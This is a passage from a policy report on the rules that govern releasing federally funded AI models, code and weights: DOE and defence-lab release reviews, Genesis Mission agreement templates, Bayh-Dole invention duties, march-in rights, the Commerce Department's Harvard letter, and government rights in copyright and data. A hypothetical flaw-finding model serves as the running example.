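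Lincoln Laboratory staff have released work through the programme too. Veillette, Samsi and Mattioli published SEVIR (2020), a public data set of more than 10,000 storms and other weather events recorded by radar and satellite. Another project released flight-simulator records so that outside teams could train models to recognise pilots' manoeuvres. Both data sets have little obvious potential for harm, so their release is weak evidence of how the programme would handle a riskier model.

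The notice on hydra-zen credits both the cooperative agreement and the laboratory contract, and the library was released under Statement A. Joint work probably has to meet the laboratory's requirements generally, because Lincoln Laboratory staff keep their obligations when they work with a professor. If campus researchers alone had built the flaw-finding model, they could probably publish the weights under the cooperative agreement, subject to its terms and to export controls. If a Lincoln Laboratory engineer had written the part that confirms each flaw, that part would need the laboratory's approval, and the students might have to wait. The teams would do well to agree at the start on who will build each component.

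### Releasing software from an Energy Department laboratory

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and universities run or help to run several of them. The first step in releasing a laboratory's software is to claim copyright in it. Under the standard data clause in the laboratories' operating contracts, a laboratory normally needs the department's permission to do this, though it can claim copyright in a scientific article without asking.

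At a laboratory such as Argonne, the developers first report the software to the technology transfer office, which checks who paid for it, whether it includes other people's code and whether export controls apply. If the laboratory wants to license the software commercially, it asks the Department of Energy's patent counsel for permission to assert copyright. Under the clause, counsel should try to respond within 90 days of a complete request. If the laboratory wants an open-source release, it needs approval from the programme that funded the work, and a programme can give blanket approval for everything it funds. The laboratory chooses a licence and registers the software in DOE CODE, a public catalogue that the department's scientific information office maintains.

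Argonne released DeepHyper, which automates the design and tuning of neural networks, as open-source software. Its repository carries a UChicago Argonne copyright notice and a BSD licence. DeepHyper has no distribution letter because the Pentagon's system does not apply to it.

This process mainly deals with ownership and getting publicly funded software into use. The laboratories also screen for classified and export-controlled material, and those that design nuclear weapons take this screening very seriously. But under blanket approval, possibly nobody outside the laboratory considers a particular program before its release.

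### What the Genesis Mission adds

Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train scientific AI models on federal data with the national laboratories' computers. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Energy Secretary to write standard model-sharing agreements and clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, but did not set those terms itself. The Institute for Law & AI says the order cannot create new funding or legal authority, but sees an opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research.

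The Department of Energy published detailed terms on 2 July 2026 in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). These are templates for teams that win Genesis funding, and the signed agreements may differ.

A laboratory's operating contract governs what its staff produce, while a university partner's work falls under the university's agreement with the department. The laboratories' contracts now contain a matching clause. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* and a contract modification at Brookhaven National Laboratory both apply the usual data clause to Genesis work, along with any rights in an approved partnership agreement, unless patent counsel directs otherwise.

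Between the partners, each owns what it develops alone, and they jointly own what they develop together. For a model made by fine-tuning an existing one, the template offers three options. The developer can own the weights, the partners can own them jointly, or the laboratory can own the architecture and training code while the university owns the weights. Even an owner may not be free to release a model, because the template requires the partners to coordinate before either distributes project models outside the team.

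The template's data use agreement requires the partners to carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing before they release a model that could enable harmful capabilities, such as pathogen design, chemical weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. In red-team testing, testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The partners may put a high-risk model behind access controls or withhold it. If they release it, they must add restrictions on use and technical safeguards in proportion to the risk.

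These are good terms, and stronger on misuse than anything in the Pentagon's distribution rules. They have some weaknesses:

- The partners do the assessment themselves, and the template sets no threshold for what counts as too dangerous.
- The template suggests permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT for open-source releases. These contain no restrictions on use, so they would not satisfy the rule for high-risk models.
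- Teams can instead sign a shorter partnership agreement that involves no data use agreement. Under this version they agree to make everything they generate, including weights, public under an open-source licence. Each partner has 30 days to object to a publication, and the other must consider the objection but can publish anyway. This version does not require a safety assessment.

The third weakness seems the most serious. A team chooses between the two forms largely based on whether it wants to keep data confidential, so it could choose the open form for ordinary scientific reasons and get no misuse review.

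Another term gives American organisations a head start. For two years after a project ends, participants need the department's approval to share non-public data or intellectual property with foreign-controlled organisations. Free licences to the general public are exempt. Under this term, a university would need approval to share unpublished weights with a South Korean partner, but not to post them publicly under a free licence.

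The department has also adopted a policy of open weights for some of its own models. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, beginning with Genesis-Science-1 (Department of Energy, 2026). It is working with the company Arcee on the model, which FedScoop reported at the time was still in development. Universities and others can offer data and evaluations through a portal the department runs at Argonne (Department of Energy, 2026). The department does not specify a licence for the finished model (Department of Energy, 2026).

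Contributions to the initiative pass through five reviews: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. None is specifically about misuse. For the first round of training data, applications closed on 14 August and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August, so the reviews had to fit into two weeks. That may be enough time to check the rights to a data set, but it is very little time to work out what a model might learn from it.

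If the flaw-finding model were a Genesis project with a data use agreement, the partners would have to test it before release, because the template lists exploitation of critical infrastructure among the risks that require testing. They might decide to offer utilities hosted access and keep the weights private. The two foreign students would need any required government approval before working with export-controlled parts of the model. Under the shorter agreement, the team would have promised at the start to publish the weights.

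### How much the reviews catch, and how long they take

A laboratory's sponsor and contract are a better guide to whether it routinely reviews releases than its status as an FFRDC. Staff at defence FFRDCs expect to get approval for a paper or a program even when nobody suspects a problem. Defence UARCs also review releases, as does a campus laboratory that has accepted the Pentagon's disclosure clause. But the National Science Foundation sponsors several FFRDCs, mostly astronomical observatories, whose scientists publish much as other academics do.

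The reviews also look for different things. Defence reviewers look for classified information, export-controlled technology, other companies' secrets and details that could harm military operations. The Energy Department's ordinary software process concentrates on ownership, funding and export control. Of the procedures described here, only the longer Genesis agreement requires anyone to test for misuse. A reviewer in either system may well notice that a tool is dangerous, though, and the defence centres employ people unusually well qualified to judge an offensive hacking tool.

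It is hard to say what all this costs in time. The available numbers are deadlines and targets:

| Procedure | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Request for material under Statement F | 30 days |
| Copyright request to Energy Department patent counsel | 90 days, as a target |
| Partner's objection to a Genesis publication | 30 days |

The 30-day limit for Statement F does not help a laboratory that wants to publish. If the controlling office fails to answer, the material may go to other parts of the Defense Department under Statement E, but it does not become public.

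No public figures appear to exist on how long reviews take at Lincoln Laboratory, the SEI or Argonne, or on how many releases they delay, alter or refuse. Refused releases normally leave no public trace, so outsiders mostly see the approved ones. Without those figures, they cannot tell whether the defence reviews stop dangerous software or mostly delay harmless software by a few weeks. The sponsors could publish annual counts of requests and refusals, along with median review times, without revealing anything sensitive. Universities thinking of copying the system should ask for these figures first.

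## Inventions: what the Bayh-Dole Act requires and what it leaves free

The Bayh-Dole Act lets a university own inventions made with federal money, but the university owes the government certain duties in return, even where it is free to publish. Before Congress passed the Act in 1980, the government usually kept ownership of these inventions and did little with them. It held as many as 30,000 patents and had licensed less than 5% of them by 1978, according to *Comments to OSTP Regarding Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that supports the Act.

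The Act applies to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The duties for these awards are in a standard clause, printed in *Standard patent rights clauses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Act generally does not cover awards known as "other transactions", so a laboratory with one has to look for invention terms in the agreement itself.

The clause covers any "subject invention", meaning one that is or may be patentable and that someone conceived, or first made to work, under the award. If a student thought of the flaw-finding method before the grant began but first got it working with grant money, the method is still a subject invention.

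### From the inventor's report to the patent

The first deadline is counted from 1 March 2026, when the flaw-finding laboratory gave its technology transfer office (TTO) a written report. The dates below assume that the university uses all the time it is allowed.

| Duty | Time allowed | If nothing is public | If the paper went online on 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the invention to the agency | Two months from the inventor's written report | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
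| Elect title (tell the agency that the university will own the invention) | Two years from the report to the agency, which can shorten this after publication | 1 May 2028 | As early as 1 January 2027, if the agency shortens it |
| File a first patent application | One year from electing title, or the end of the US grace period if sooner | 1 May 2029 | 2 March 2027 |

The report to the agency must name the award and the inventors and explain how the invention works. It must also mention any publication and any manuscript the researchers have submitted. If a journal later accepts a manuscript, the university must promptly tell the agency. The clause does not let the agency object to publication or delay it.

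Patent law is more likely to cause a delay. An inventor who publishes has one year to apply for a US patent, but most other countries have no general grace period, so posting a paper on arXiv usually ends the chance of a European patent. A TTO that wants foreign rights will therefore ask the laboratory to wait until the TTO has filed a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures an early date. This can take only days if the manuscript is finished, and after filing, the TTO has no patent reason to hold anything back. If the TTO filed on the morning of 2 March and the laboratory posted the paper that afternoon, the full US application and any foreign ones would be due ten months later, by 2 January 2027.

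Patenting an invention also makes it public. The application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to use it, and the Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months. A laboratory that thinks its training method is too dangerous to describe should not apply to patent it.

A university that elects title takes on further duties:

- If the agency asks, it must report on use of the invention, at most once a year. The report covers the stage of development, the first commercial sale or use, and gross royalties. The agency can reasonably request other data, which might include evidence of misuse, but the clause does not mention misuse.
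- It may not give a company an exclusive licence to use or sell the invention in the United States unless the company agrees to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the country. The agency can waive this. It is hard to say what "manufacture" means for software that anyone can copy, but the rule does not apply to nonexclusive licences, so an open release avoids the problem.
- It must share royalties with the inventors and spend what remains, after expenses, on research or education. It must also make reasonable efforts to license to small businesses.

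Subcontractors also get some protection. A defence company that subcontracts work to a university laboratory may control when the laboratory can publish, but it cannot demand the laboratory's subject inventions in return for the subcontract.

### What the government gets, and what a missed deadline costs

In return for funding the research, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention, or have contractors use it on its behalf, anywhere in the world. If the university patented its method for training the flaw-finding model, the Defense Department could use that method without paying. The licence permits this use but does not oblige the laboratory to hand over the model's weights. Any right the government has to those files must come from other terms in the award.

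If the university misses the deadline for reporting the invention or electing title, the agency can require it to sign over ownership. A university that elected title but reported late, or never reported, can also lose the free licence it would otherwise keep. Since 2018 the agency has had no deadline to act, so an old mistake can remain a risk for the life of a patent.

Mondaq's *Bayh Dole Compliance Requires Your Attention* describes such takings of title as extremely rare. In one case, a small company called Campbell Plastics developed a welding method for gas masks under an Army contract but did not report it in the required way. The Army took title, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld this in 2004. Universities can also ask for more time, and agencies often have little reason to refuse.

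None of this stops a laboratory from publishing. If it posted everything on 2 March and the TTO then forgot to report the invention, the government might end up owning a patent right, but the paper and weights would still be public.

### Why the inventor's signature matters

The Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) that a university does not own an invention merely because it received the grant. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, had agreed in writing to assign future inventions to the university. Stanford then arranged for him to learn a DNA-copying technique at Cetus, a biotechnology company, where he signed a form that immediately assigned his inventions to Cetus. The work led to a method for measuring HIV in blood, which Stanford patented. Roche, which had bought Cetus's DNA-copying business, sold test kits.

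Stanford sued Roche, arguing that Bayh-Dole automatically gave the university the inventions because federal money had supported the research. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that inventors own their inventions first, and that the Act lets a university keep only the rights it has obtained from them. The Federal Circuit had already held that an inventor's immediate assignment of his rights to Cetus took priority over his promise to assign them to Stanford in the future.

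The standard clause now requires universities to get written assignments of invention rights from their technical employees. It does not cover contributors who are not employees, which in an AI laboratory may include visitors and students on outside fellowships. Internships are a bigger problem. If one of the two doctoral students worked on the flaw-finding method during a summer at a software company and signed that company's standard form, the company may own a share of the invention.

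Under US patent law, each co-owner can normally license a patent without asking the others. If a university and a company co-own a patent, the university could write a licence that forbids using the method to attack hospitals, and the company could license the same method with no conditions. A technology transfer office that wants to use patents to control misuse should first check every contributor's agreements.

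### Which parts of an AI system count

Bayh-Dole's duties apply only to inventions that are or may be patentable, and much of an AI system is not, mainly because abstract ideas cannot be patented. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on using a computer as a middleman to reduce the risk that one party to a trade fails to pay. It applied a two-step test. A court first asks whether the patent claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If so, the court looks for something inventive in the rest of the claim, and an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

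The Federal Circuit applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. The court held that using generic machine learning in a new field is not patentable if the patent discloses no improvement to the machine learning itself. Training a model repeatedly on new data did not make the methods patentable, because that is how machine learning ordinarily works, and doing a human task faster did not either.

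The result differs for each part of the flaw-finding system:

- **Training method.** This has the best chance. Suppose the laboratory found a way to use program crashes as feedback that cuts the computing power needed for training. That is arguably an improvement to machine learning. Later in 2025 a Patent Office appeals panel that included the agency's director accepted a method for teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones, for similar reasons. Applying a standard training method to a collection of software flaws would probably fail under *Recentive*.
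- **Architecture.** A new arrangement of the network may qualify if it makes the system work better as a computer system, for example by using less memory. A claim that mostly describes mathematical operations is in more trouble.
- **Weights.** A list of numbers is information, and patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. A lawyer could instead claim a computer running the trained model, but that claim would still have to pass *Alice*. Anyone who retrained the model would also get different numbers.
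- **Dataset.** The collection itself is not patentable. A new technique for producing it might be, such as a way to plant realistic flaws in working programs.

The weights, which an attacker would most want, are the part of a model least likely to be a subject invention. Releasing them could still start the one-year period for filing a patent application on the architecture or training method, because others could then use and inspect the model. Copyright may protect code, and perhaps weights, but Bayh-Dole does not govern copyright.

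In doubtful cases the university's technology transfer office will often report the invention, because the definition includes inventions that "may be" patentable and losing title would be much worse than filing an unnecessary report. The university can decline title later. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) found that recipients do so mostly because they see little commercial potential.

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a bill in Congress, would change the legal test by removing many of the limits that judges have placed on software patents. In July 2026 a group that campaigns for Bayh-Dole was still urging the Senate Judiciary Committee to advance the bill, according to the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin*. If the bill passed, more AI work would count as a subject invention and reach the TTO.

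### March-in rights favour wider use

March-in rights are the strongest power that the government keeps over an invention that a university owns. The agency that funded the research can require the university, or a company holding an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. It has to show one of four things:

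- The owner is not doing enough to put the invention to practical use, and is unlikely to do so reasonably soon.
- A health or safety need exists that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting.
- The owner or its licensees are not meeting public-use requirements in federal regulations.
- The agreement to manufacture in the United States is missing or a licensee has broken it.

The second ground mentions safety, but it too can only result in another licence. If the university refused to license the flaw-finding method to a hospital network that needed it to protect its systems, the agency might march in on the hospitals' behalf. But the agency could not use march-in to stop the university from licensing the same method to a careless company.

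Withholding an invention could even give the agency a reason to march in and compel a patent licence, because an unused invention has not reached practical application. That term means that people are using the invention and that the public can get its benefits on reasonable terms. The risk to a cautious laboratory seems small, however, because hosted access for hospitals and utilities might well meet that standard. A compelled licence also would not include unpublished weights, so the new licensee would have to train its own model.

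March-in is also slow. The agency must first write to the owner and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, it must issue a formal notice that gives the factual basis for march-in. Under the U.S. Code, orders based on a lack of practical application or on public-use rules cannot take effect until appeals are over, and an AI model could be obsolete by then.

No agency has ever exercised march-in rights, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026). Agencies have received about a dozen petitions, most about the price of drugs or other medical products, and refused them all. The best-known petition concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that drew on University of California patents and could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department replied in 2023 that patients could already get the drug, and that march-in would take too long to lower its price much before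 the patents expired.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed letting agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to use march-in rights. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported the idea, but every university that commented opposed it. Two years later NIST had no date for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree. The proposal would have made march-in easier to use against an expensive product, but would not have let agencies use it to withdraw a dangerous one.

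### The powers that can hold an invention back

The Act allows agencies to depart from university ownership in a few cases. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* lets an agency restrict or remove the right to keep title in "exceptional circumstances", if doing so would better promote the Act's objectives. The agency must send the Commerce Department a copy of its decision, with a written justification, within 30 days of the award. Commerce can object, and the university can appeal.

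This power is poorly suited to AI safety. The Act's objectives are mainly to get inventions used and manufactured in the United States, so an agency would have to explain how keeping an invention off the market serves those objectives. It would also have to decide before the laboratory had built anything. Taking title gives the agency a patent right, which does not by itself require anyone to keep the invention secret.

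Agencies have used their control over inventions for other purposes. In 2021 the Energy Department declared exceptional circumstances across its science and energy programmes to strengthen the rules on US manufacture. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026) complains that the department's nuclear energy policy forbids patents on inventions and has researchers publish them instead, where foreign rivals can read them. If that description is right, the department is using its funding terms to make technology more open.

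Under a separate exception, a body with legal authority to conduct foreign intelligence or counterintelligence can restrict title if it finds this necessary to protect the security of those activities. It does not have to file its decision with Commerce. The NSA might use this exception if it paid for the flaw-finding model, but it would probably rely on classification or a publication clause to keep the work secret. Another exception covers naval nuclear and weapons programmes at certain Energy Department facilities.

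Patent secrecy orders are the only power discussed here that can bar a researcher from disclosing their work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, regardless of who funded the research. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Violating one can lead to prison and the loss of the patent. The government has kept roughly 6,000 orders in force in recent years, many of them on inventions it paid for.

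George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The order barred him from discussing the invention, though the work was unclassified and came from an ordinary university department. The chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly that the order threatened academic freedom, and the government withdrew it in June. Davida later joined the study group that recommended voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers, but dissented from its report.

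NSDD-189, the directive that favours open research, would not prevent a similar order today, because it makes an exception for statutes. An order on the flaw-finding laboratory's training method would stop the researchers from publishing the method and probably any code that reveals it. It is less clear that releasing the weights would disclose the invention.

A more basic weakness is that the Patent Office sees only what people try to patent, and may see it too late. An order can't keep a method secret if the laboratory has already posted its paper, and the defence agencies never see the method through this route if the laboratory doesn't apply for a patent. The power therefore mainly affects researchers who apply for patents, which many AI researchers don't do.

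### The Commerce Department and Harvard

For 45 years universities could assume that the government was unlikely to use most of its patent powers. On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president to announce a review of the university's federally funded research and the start of a march-in process. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* lists three alleged failures: reporting inventions and electing title late, neglecting the preference for US industry, and not taking effective steps toward practical use. Harvard had until 5 September to list its federally funded patents, according to WSGR's *Department of Commerce Initiates Bayh-Dole Compliance Review* (2025).

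The letter combined two powers. If Harvard had missed reporting deadlines, an agency could take title to an invention. If Harvard had failed to develop an invention or had ignored the manufacturing rule, an agency could compel licences. Both powers require facts about particular inventions, which the department asked Harvard to supply. *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, an analysis by the law firm Tarter Krinsky & Drogin, points out that the department had skipped the informal stage that the regulations require. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, told Higher Ed Dive that the department had not set out any legal theory.

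Commerce also lacks the authority to use march-in rights on inventions from research that another agency funded. Most of Harvard's federal research money has come from the health department, so Commerce would need that department's help to compel licences to the resulting inventions.

The patent dispute was part of a larger conflict in which the administration had already frozen Harvard's grants over its handling of antisemitism, among other complaints, and Harvard had sued. If Commerce went ahead, Harvard could argue that the government had taken private property without compensation. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, another law firm's analysis, argues that the usual factors favour Harvard, because compelled licences could reduce the value of its existing deals and the government had singled out one university after decades of not using the power. The government's best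 reply is that Harvard accepted these conditions when it took the money. That reply seems strong where Harvard did miss a deadline, but it is weaker as a defence of a general threat, because the conditions also include procedures that the government must follow.

The department does not appear to have announced any result. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had yet exercised march-in rights. The larger dispute, over more than $2 billion in Harvard's grants, has gone further in court. In October 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston seemed inclined to reject the government's argument that another court should have heard the case, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

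### Proposals to take a share of the revenue

A month after the letter, Lutnick proposed that the government receive half of what universities earn from federally funded patents. Zhang (2025) reports in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that Lutnick wanted to start with a few universities and then reach a "master deal" with the rest. NIST soon issued a broad funding notice under which it may require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue.

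Lutnick argues that taxpayers pay for the research and should share the profit, as an investor would. The Bayh-Dole Coalition replies that taxpayers already benefit through new companies, jobs and economic output, and that Congress considered a similar scheme while drafting the Act but dropped it because agencies thought it would deter licensing. Stephen Ezell of ITIF adds that the government already collects 20 times more in tax from university research parks than it would get from half of university royalties. Some critics of universities object instead that exclusive licences keep useful knowledge from other researchers, and say universities should make more discoveries freely available, which a half share for the government would not achieve.

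The Act requires a university to spend its net royalties on research or education, which leaves no obvious room for a payment to the Treasury. Congress would probably have to change the law to create a general scheme, though an agency might try to negotiate a share of the royalties through individual awards.

Universities have not had to accept a general revenue share so far. In January 2026 the Bayh-Dole Coalition reported signs that its campaign against the idea was working, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The Commerce Department has continued to seek returns elsewhere. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* that in July the department planned to require seven technology companies to hand over equity in exchange for funding. In October Joseph Allen, the coalition's executive director, was still arguing against proposals to manage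 federal research like a government venture fund, in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026).

Another idea, suggested in the July 2026 White House science report *Science: A New Golden Age*, is to give some grants directly to scientists instead of their universities. This could matter more for AI because researchers might have to make release decisions themselves, with no sponsored programs office or TTO formally involved. The coalition objects that researchers would have to handle commercialisation on their own.

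### What this leverage could do to an AI release

Bayh-Dole would give a Commerce official very little help in stopping the flaw-finding laboratory from publishing its model weights. The official could check whether the university had reported the invention on time, and the agency that funded the work could perhaps take title if it had not, but neither step would prevent publication.

Informal pressure might work better. MIT's licensing office handles more than 600 invention disclosures a year and manages more than 11,000 issued and pending patents. A university with a portfolio that size has probably reported some inventions late, and a few of its medical patents may be worth far more to it than any AI model. If an official hinted at an audit while asking to delay a release, the university's administration might press the laboratory to agree. There is no public evidence that this has happened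 over an AI release. However, Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* suggests that the Harvard letter may have been meant to create public pressure.

Such pressure could just as easily push a laboratory to release a tool it would rather withhold. Officials who want American companies to have the tool quickly could complain that the university is not putting its invention to practical use. Whether officials asked for release or restraint, their request would come without a test of the model or a written standard for unacceptable danger.

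The government's supporters can fairly say that universities agreed to these terms and have little reason to comply if the government never uses its power. Universities answer that companies will not invest in inventions that the government might seize for political reasons. Both arguments are about money and ownership, so they matter a good deal for a new drug, which may need years of investment protected by a patent, but much less for a model that a student can upload for free.

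A revenue share would probably have a modest effect too. Ouellette notes that many universities make no money from patents after all costs. If the government took half the income, a technology transfer office would have less reason to patent a borderline AI method or ask for a delay before publication, and the laboratory would be more likely to post the method at once.

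## Code, weights and data: who owns them and what the government may do with them

The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions, but most of what an AI laboratory uploads is code, weights and data, which patents seldom protect. Copyright law, the terms of the award and university policy determine who owns these files. The owner can release them under a licence that forbids harmful uses. But the government usually acquires its own rights in the files when it funds the work, and a later university licence does not remove those rights.

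### Who owns the code

Under patent law, inventors own their inventions until they sign them over, as Stanford v. Roche confirmed. The Copyright Act instead treats an employer as the author of whatever its employees write as part of their jobs, so a university owns a staff programmer's code from the start. Universities traditionally let professors keep the copyright in books and articles, but less often in software. It is unclear whether the law itself makes an exception for academic work.

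Students are a harder case because many are not employees. A doctoral student paid from a grant to write the code is probably an employee for that purpose. A student on an outside fellowship probably owns their code unless they have assigned the copyright, which must be done in writing.

University policies fill in much of the rest, and they differ:

- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns work that its staff and students produce under a sponsored research agreement, or with significant use of funds or facilities that MIT administers. Ordinary use of an office or library does not count as significant.
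- Stanford leaves scholarly works to their authors but claims copyright in work that it funds for a specific project or that makes significant use of its resources. Its patent policy lets inventors, acting together, put an invention in the public domain if they think this would best serve technology transfer and no agreement forbids it. That permission is for inventions, so it does not settle who can license the code.
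- Carnegie Mellon lets creators dedicate their work to the public domain, in which case both they and the university give up their rights. The creators must first check that no sponsor's agreement or university assignment prevents this.

In all three, a sponsor's terms can override the default. A company that pays for a project may have negotiated ownership of the code or an option to license it, and that agreement still applies if a professor wants to share the code.

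A professor with a federal grant therefore can't assume they may release code as open source without asking the university. MIT, for example, would normally own the code and so would decide whether to license it. Many laboratories probably post code without asking, and a university has little reason to object when the code has no commercial value. Contreras notes that letting researchers publish an invention, or release it as open source, may serve a university's mission better than patenting it.

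Researchers have more reason to ask the university for approval when the licence contains restrictions. If a professor who does not own the code posts it with a ban on harmful uses, the university may have to approve the licence before anyone can enforce the ban. Dedicating the code to the public domain would make a ban impossible, since nobody would hold a copyright to enforce. So a policy that lets researchers give their work away may not let them attach conditions to it.

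Co-authorship of code creates much the same gap as co-ownership of a patent. When several people write a program together and intend their parts to form a single work, each co-owner can normally grant nonexclusive licences to the whole program, as long as they share any profits with the others. A student who owned a share could therefore license the code without the university's ban. Before release, the university's technology transfer office (TTO) should get signed assignments from all contributors, or at least their agreement to one licence.

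Code that federal employees write as part of their jobs has no US copyright, because the Copyright Act excludes works of the US government. If an Air Force officer wrote the module that confirms each flaw, the university could not use copyright to restrict that module in the United States.

### What a grant gives the government

Section 200.315 of the Uniform Guidance, reproduced in eCFR's *Intangible property*, sets the rule for grants and cooperative agreements. A university may claim copyright in anything it develops under the award, without asking the agency. The agency gets a free licence to copy, publish and use the work "for Federal purposes", and it can let others do the same. The university cannot revoke this licence, but it can still license the work to anyone else.

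This wording was still in force in early December 2026. OMB had not finalised its proposed rewrite of the grant rules, and the proposal's section-by-section explanation in the Federal Register (2026) lists no change to section 200.315.

The section does not define "federal purposes", but the phrase is hard to read narrowly. It would surely cover an agency's use of the flaw-finding model to protect its own computers. It would probably also cover a defence or intelligence agency's use of the model to prepare an attack, the use a cautious laboratory might most want to prevent.

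The agency's copyright licence also lets it require the university to make works available through public repositories that the agency chooses, which could affect a laboratory that wants to withhold something. Agencies mainly use such repositories for papers, but the right covers any copyrighted work from the award, so an agency could try to apply it to code.

Second, the government may "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use" data produced under the award. The right to obtain data matters because a copyright licence alone would not oblige the laboratory to hand over a file it had kept private. The section does not settle whether weights are data. An agency could reasonably argue that they are, because they are recorded numbers that the research produced and other scientists may need them to check the results. If that argument succeeded, the agency could publish the weights itself.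 An agency that had funded a risky model would seldom want to do so, but a laboratory should not promise outsiders that nobody else can release the weights.

Members of the public have a much weaker right to the data. When someone files a Freedom of Information Act request, the agency must request research data from the university only if the data relate to published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law. A model that finds software flaws would rarely meet that condition. Trade secrets, commercial information and material that a researcher needs to keep confidential until publication are exempt.

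The same section gives some support to a laboratory that prefers controlled access. Under it, agencies should maximise public access in a way that protects data providers' confidentiality, privacy and security, and should advise universities on how to share restricted data. The laboratory could propose hosted access for the agency's staff and vetted researchers instead of posting the weights.

The rules are stricter for property that the university acquires with the award, such as a purchased data set. The university must use it for the purpose the agency authorised and needs approval to encumber it, for example by pledging it to a lender. eCFR's *Intangible Property (PROP Article VI)* applies the general rule to Defense Department grants. The defence terms reproduced in Authors Alliance's *Legal Pathways to Open Access* (2024) require prior written approval.

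Some agencies add their own requirements. The Labor Department requires intellectual property from its discretionary awards to be available for open licensing, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Intangible property* as it stood in May 2025. The licence must let later users copy, distribute and adapt the work, and must require them to credit it. A licence that forbids particular uses might not comply, so a laboratory with such an award should get the department's agreement before adding restrictions.

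### Contracts with civilian agencies

Contracts with agencies other than the Defense Department normally use clause 52.227-14, FAR's *Rights in Data-General* (2014). By default, the government gets unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract. It can use the data for any purpose, publish them and let anyone else do the same. The *FAR Overhaul* defines "data" as recorded information in any form, including software, so weights are covered.

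Copyright reduces these rights, but except for scientific articles, the university generally needs the contracting officer's permission to claim it. The university asks in writing, identifies the material and explains how it plans to distribute it. The officer should generally agree if copyright would help people get or use the work. The officer may refuse if, for example, the government wants the material to circulate without restriction, or limiting its distribution is in the national interest.

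Most university research avoids this step. A version of the clause called Alternate IV gives permission in advance, and agencies must generally use it for basic or applied research that universities alone perform. They may not use it if one purpose of the contract is to develop software for the government to distribute to the public. It also does not apply to contracts for running government facilities, which is one reason a laboratory such as Argonne has to ask for permission.

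Once the university claims copyright, the government gets a permanent licence to copy, adapt and publicly distribute the work, but for software the licence excludes public distribution. Whether weights count as software therefore matters. The clause defines software as programs containing instructions that cause a computer to do something, and treats databases as a separate category. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they look more like a database. If that is right, the agency could publish the laboratory's weights but not its code, which is the opposite of what someone worried about misuse would want. The parties can avoid the problem by specifying in the contract who may distribute the weights.

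The university also has to mark its work with a copyright notice and an acknowledgement of government sponsorship. If it leaves off either one, the government may be able to treat the material as unlimited-rights data.

The *FAR Overhaul* also bars agencies from restricting universities' reporting of unclassified basic or applied research, except as a statute provides. But agencies may restrict the release of software that has reached "the point of practical application", or that is meant to reach that point under the project. An agency could therefore let the laboratory publish its method but block release of the working flaw-finding tool. Few other funding rules distinguish a usable tool from a description of how it works. The restriction applies only if the agency writes it into the contract, and the rule again mentions software but not weights.

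### Defence contracts

The Defense Department has its own system, in which the government's rights depend mainly on who paid. Clause 252.227-7014 has long governed software. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* told contracting officers to use a combined clause for software and technical data, 252.227-7989, from 1 February 2026. It appears to replace the older clause in new contracts, though contracts signed earlier probably keep the old one. The standard rights are:

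- Unlimited rights, if the government paid for all the development. It may use, alter or release the software for any purpose, and let others do so.
- Government purpose rights, if both sides paid. The government may do as it likes internally but may share the software outside only for government purposes, and recipients must accept limits on use and disclosure. The period is negotiable but normally lasts five years from signing, after which the government gets unlimited rights.
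- Restricted rights, if the software was developed entirely at private expense. The government may run the program on one computer at a time, make backup copies and modify it, with limited sharing for purposes such as emergency repairs.

The university keeps all rights it does not grant to the government, including the right to license the software to others. "Government purpose" excludes commercial use but includes sales and transfers to foreign governments, so the Pentagon could give a jointly funded flaw-finding tool to an ally without asking the university.

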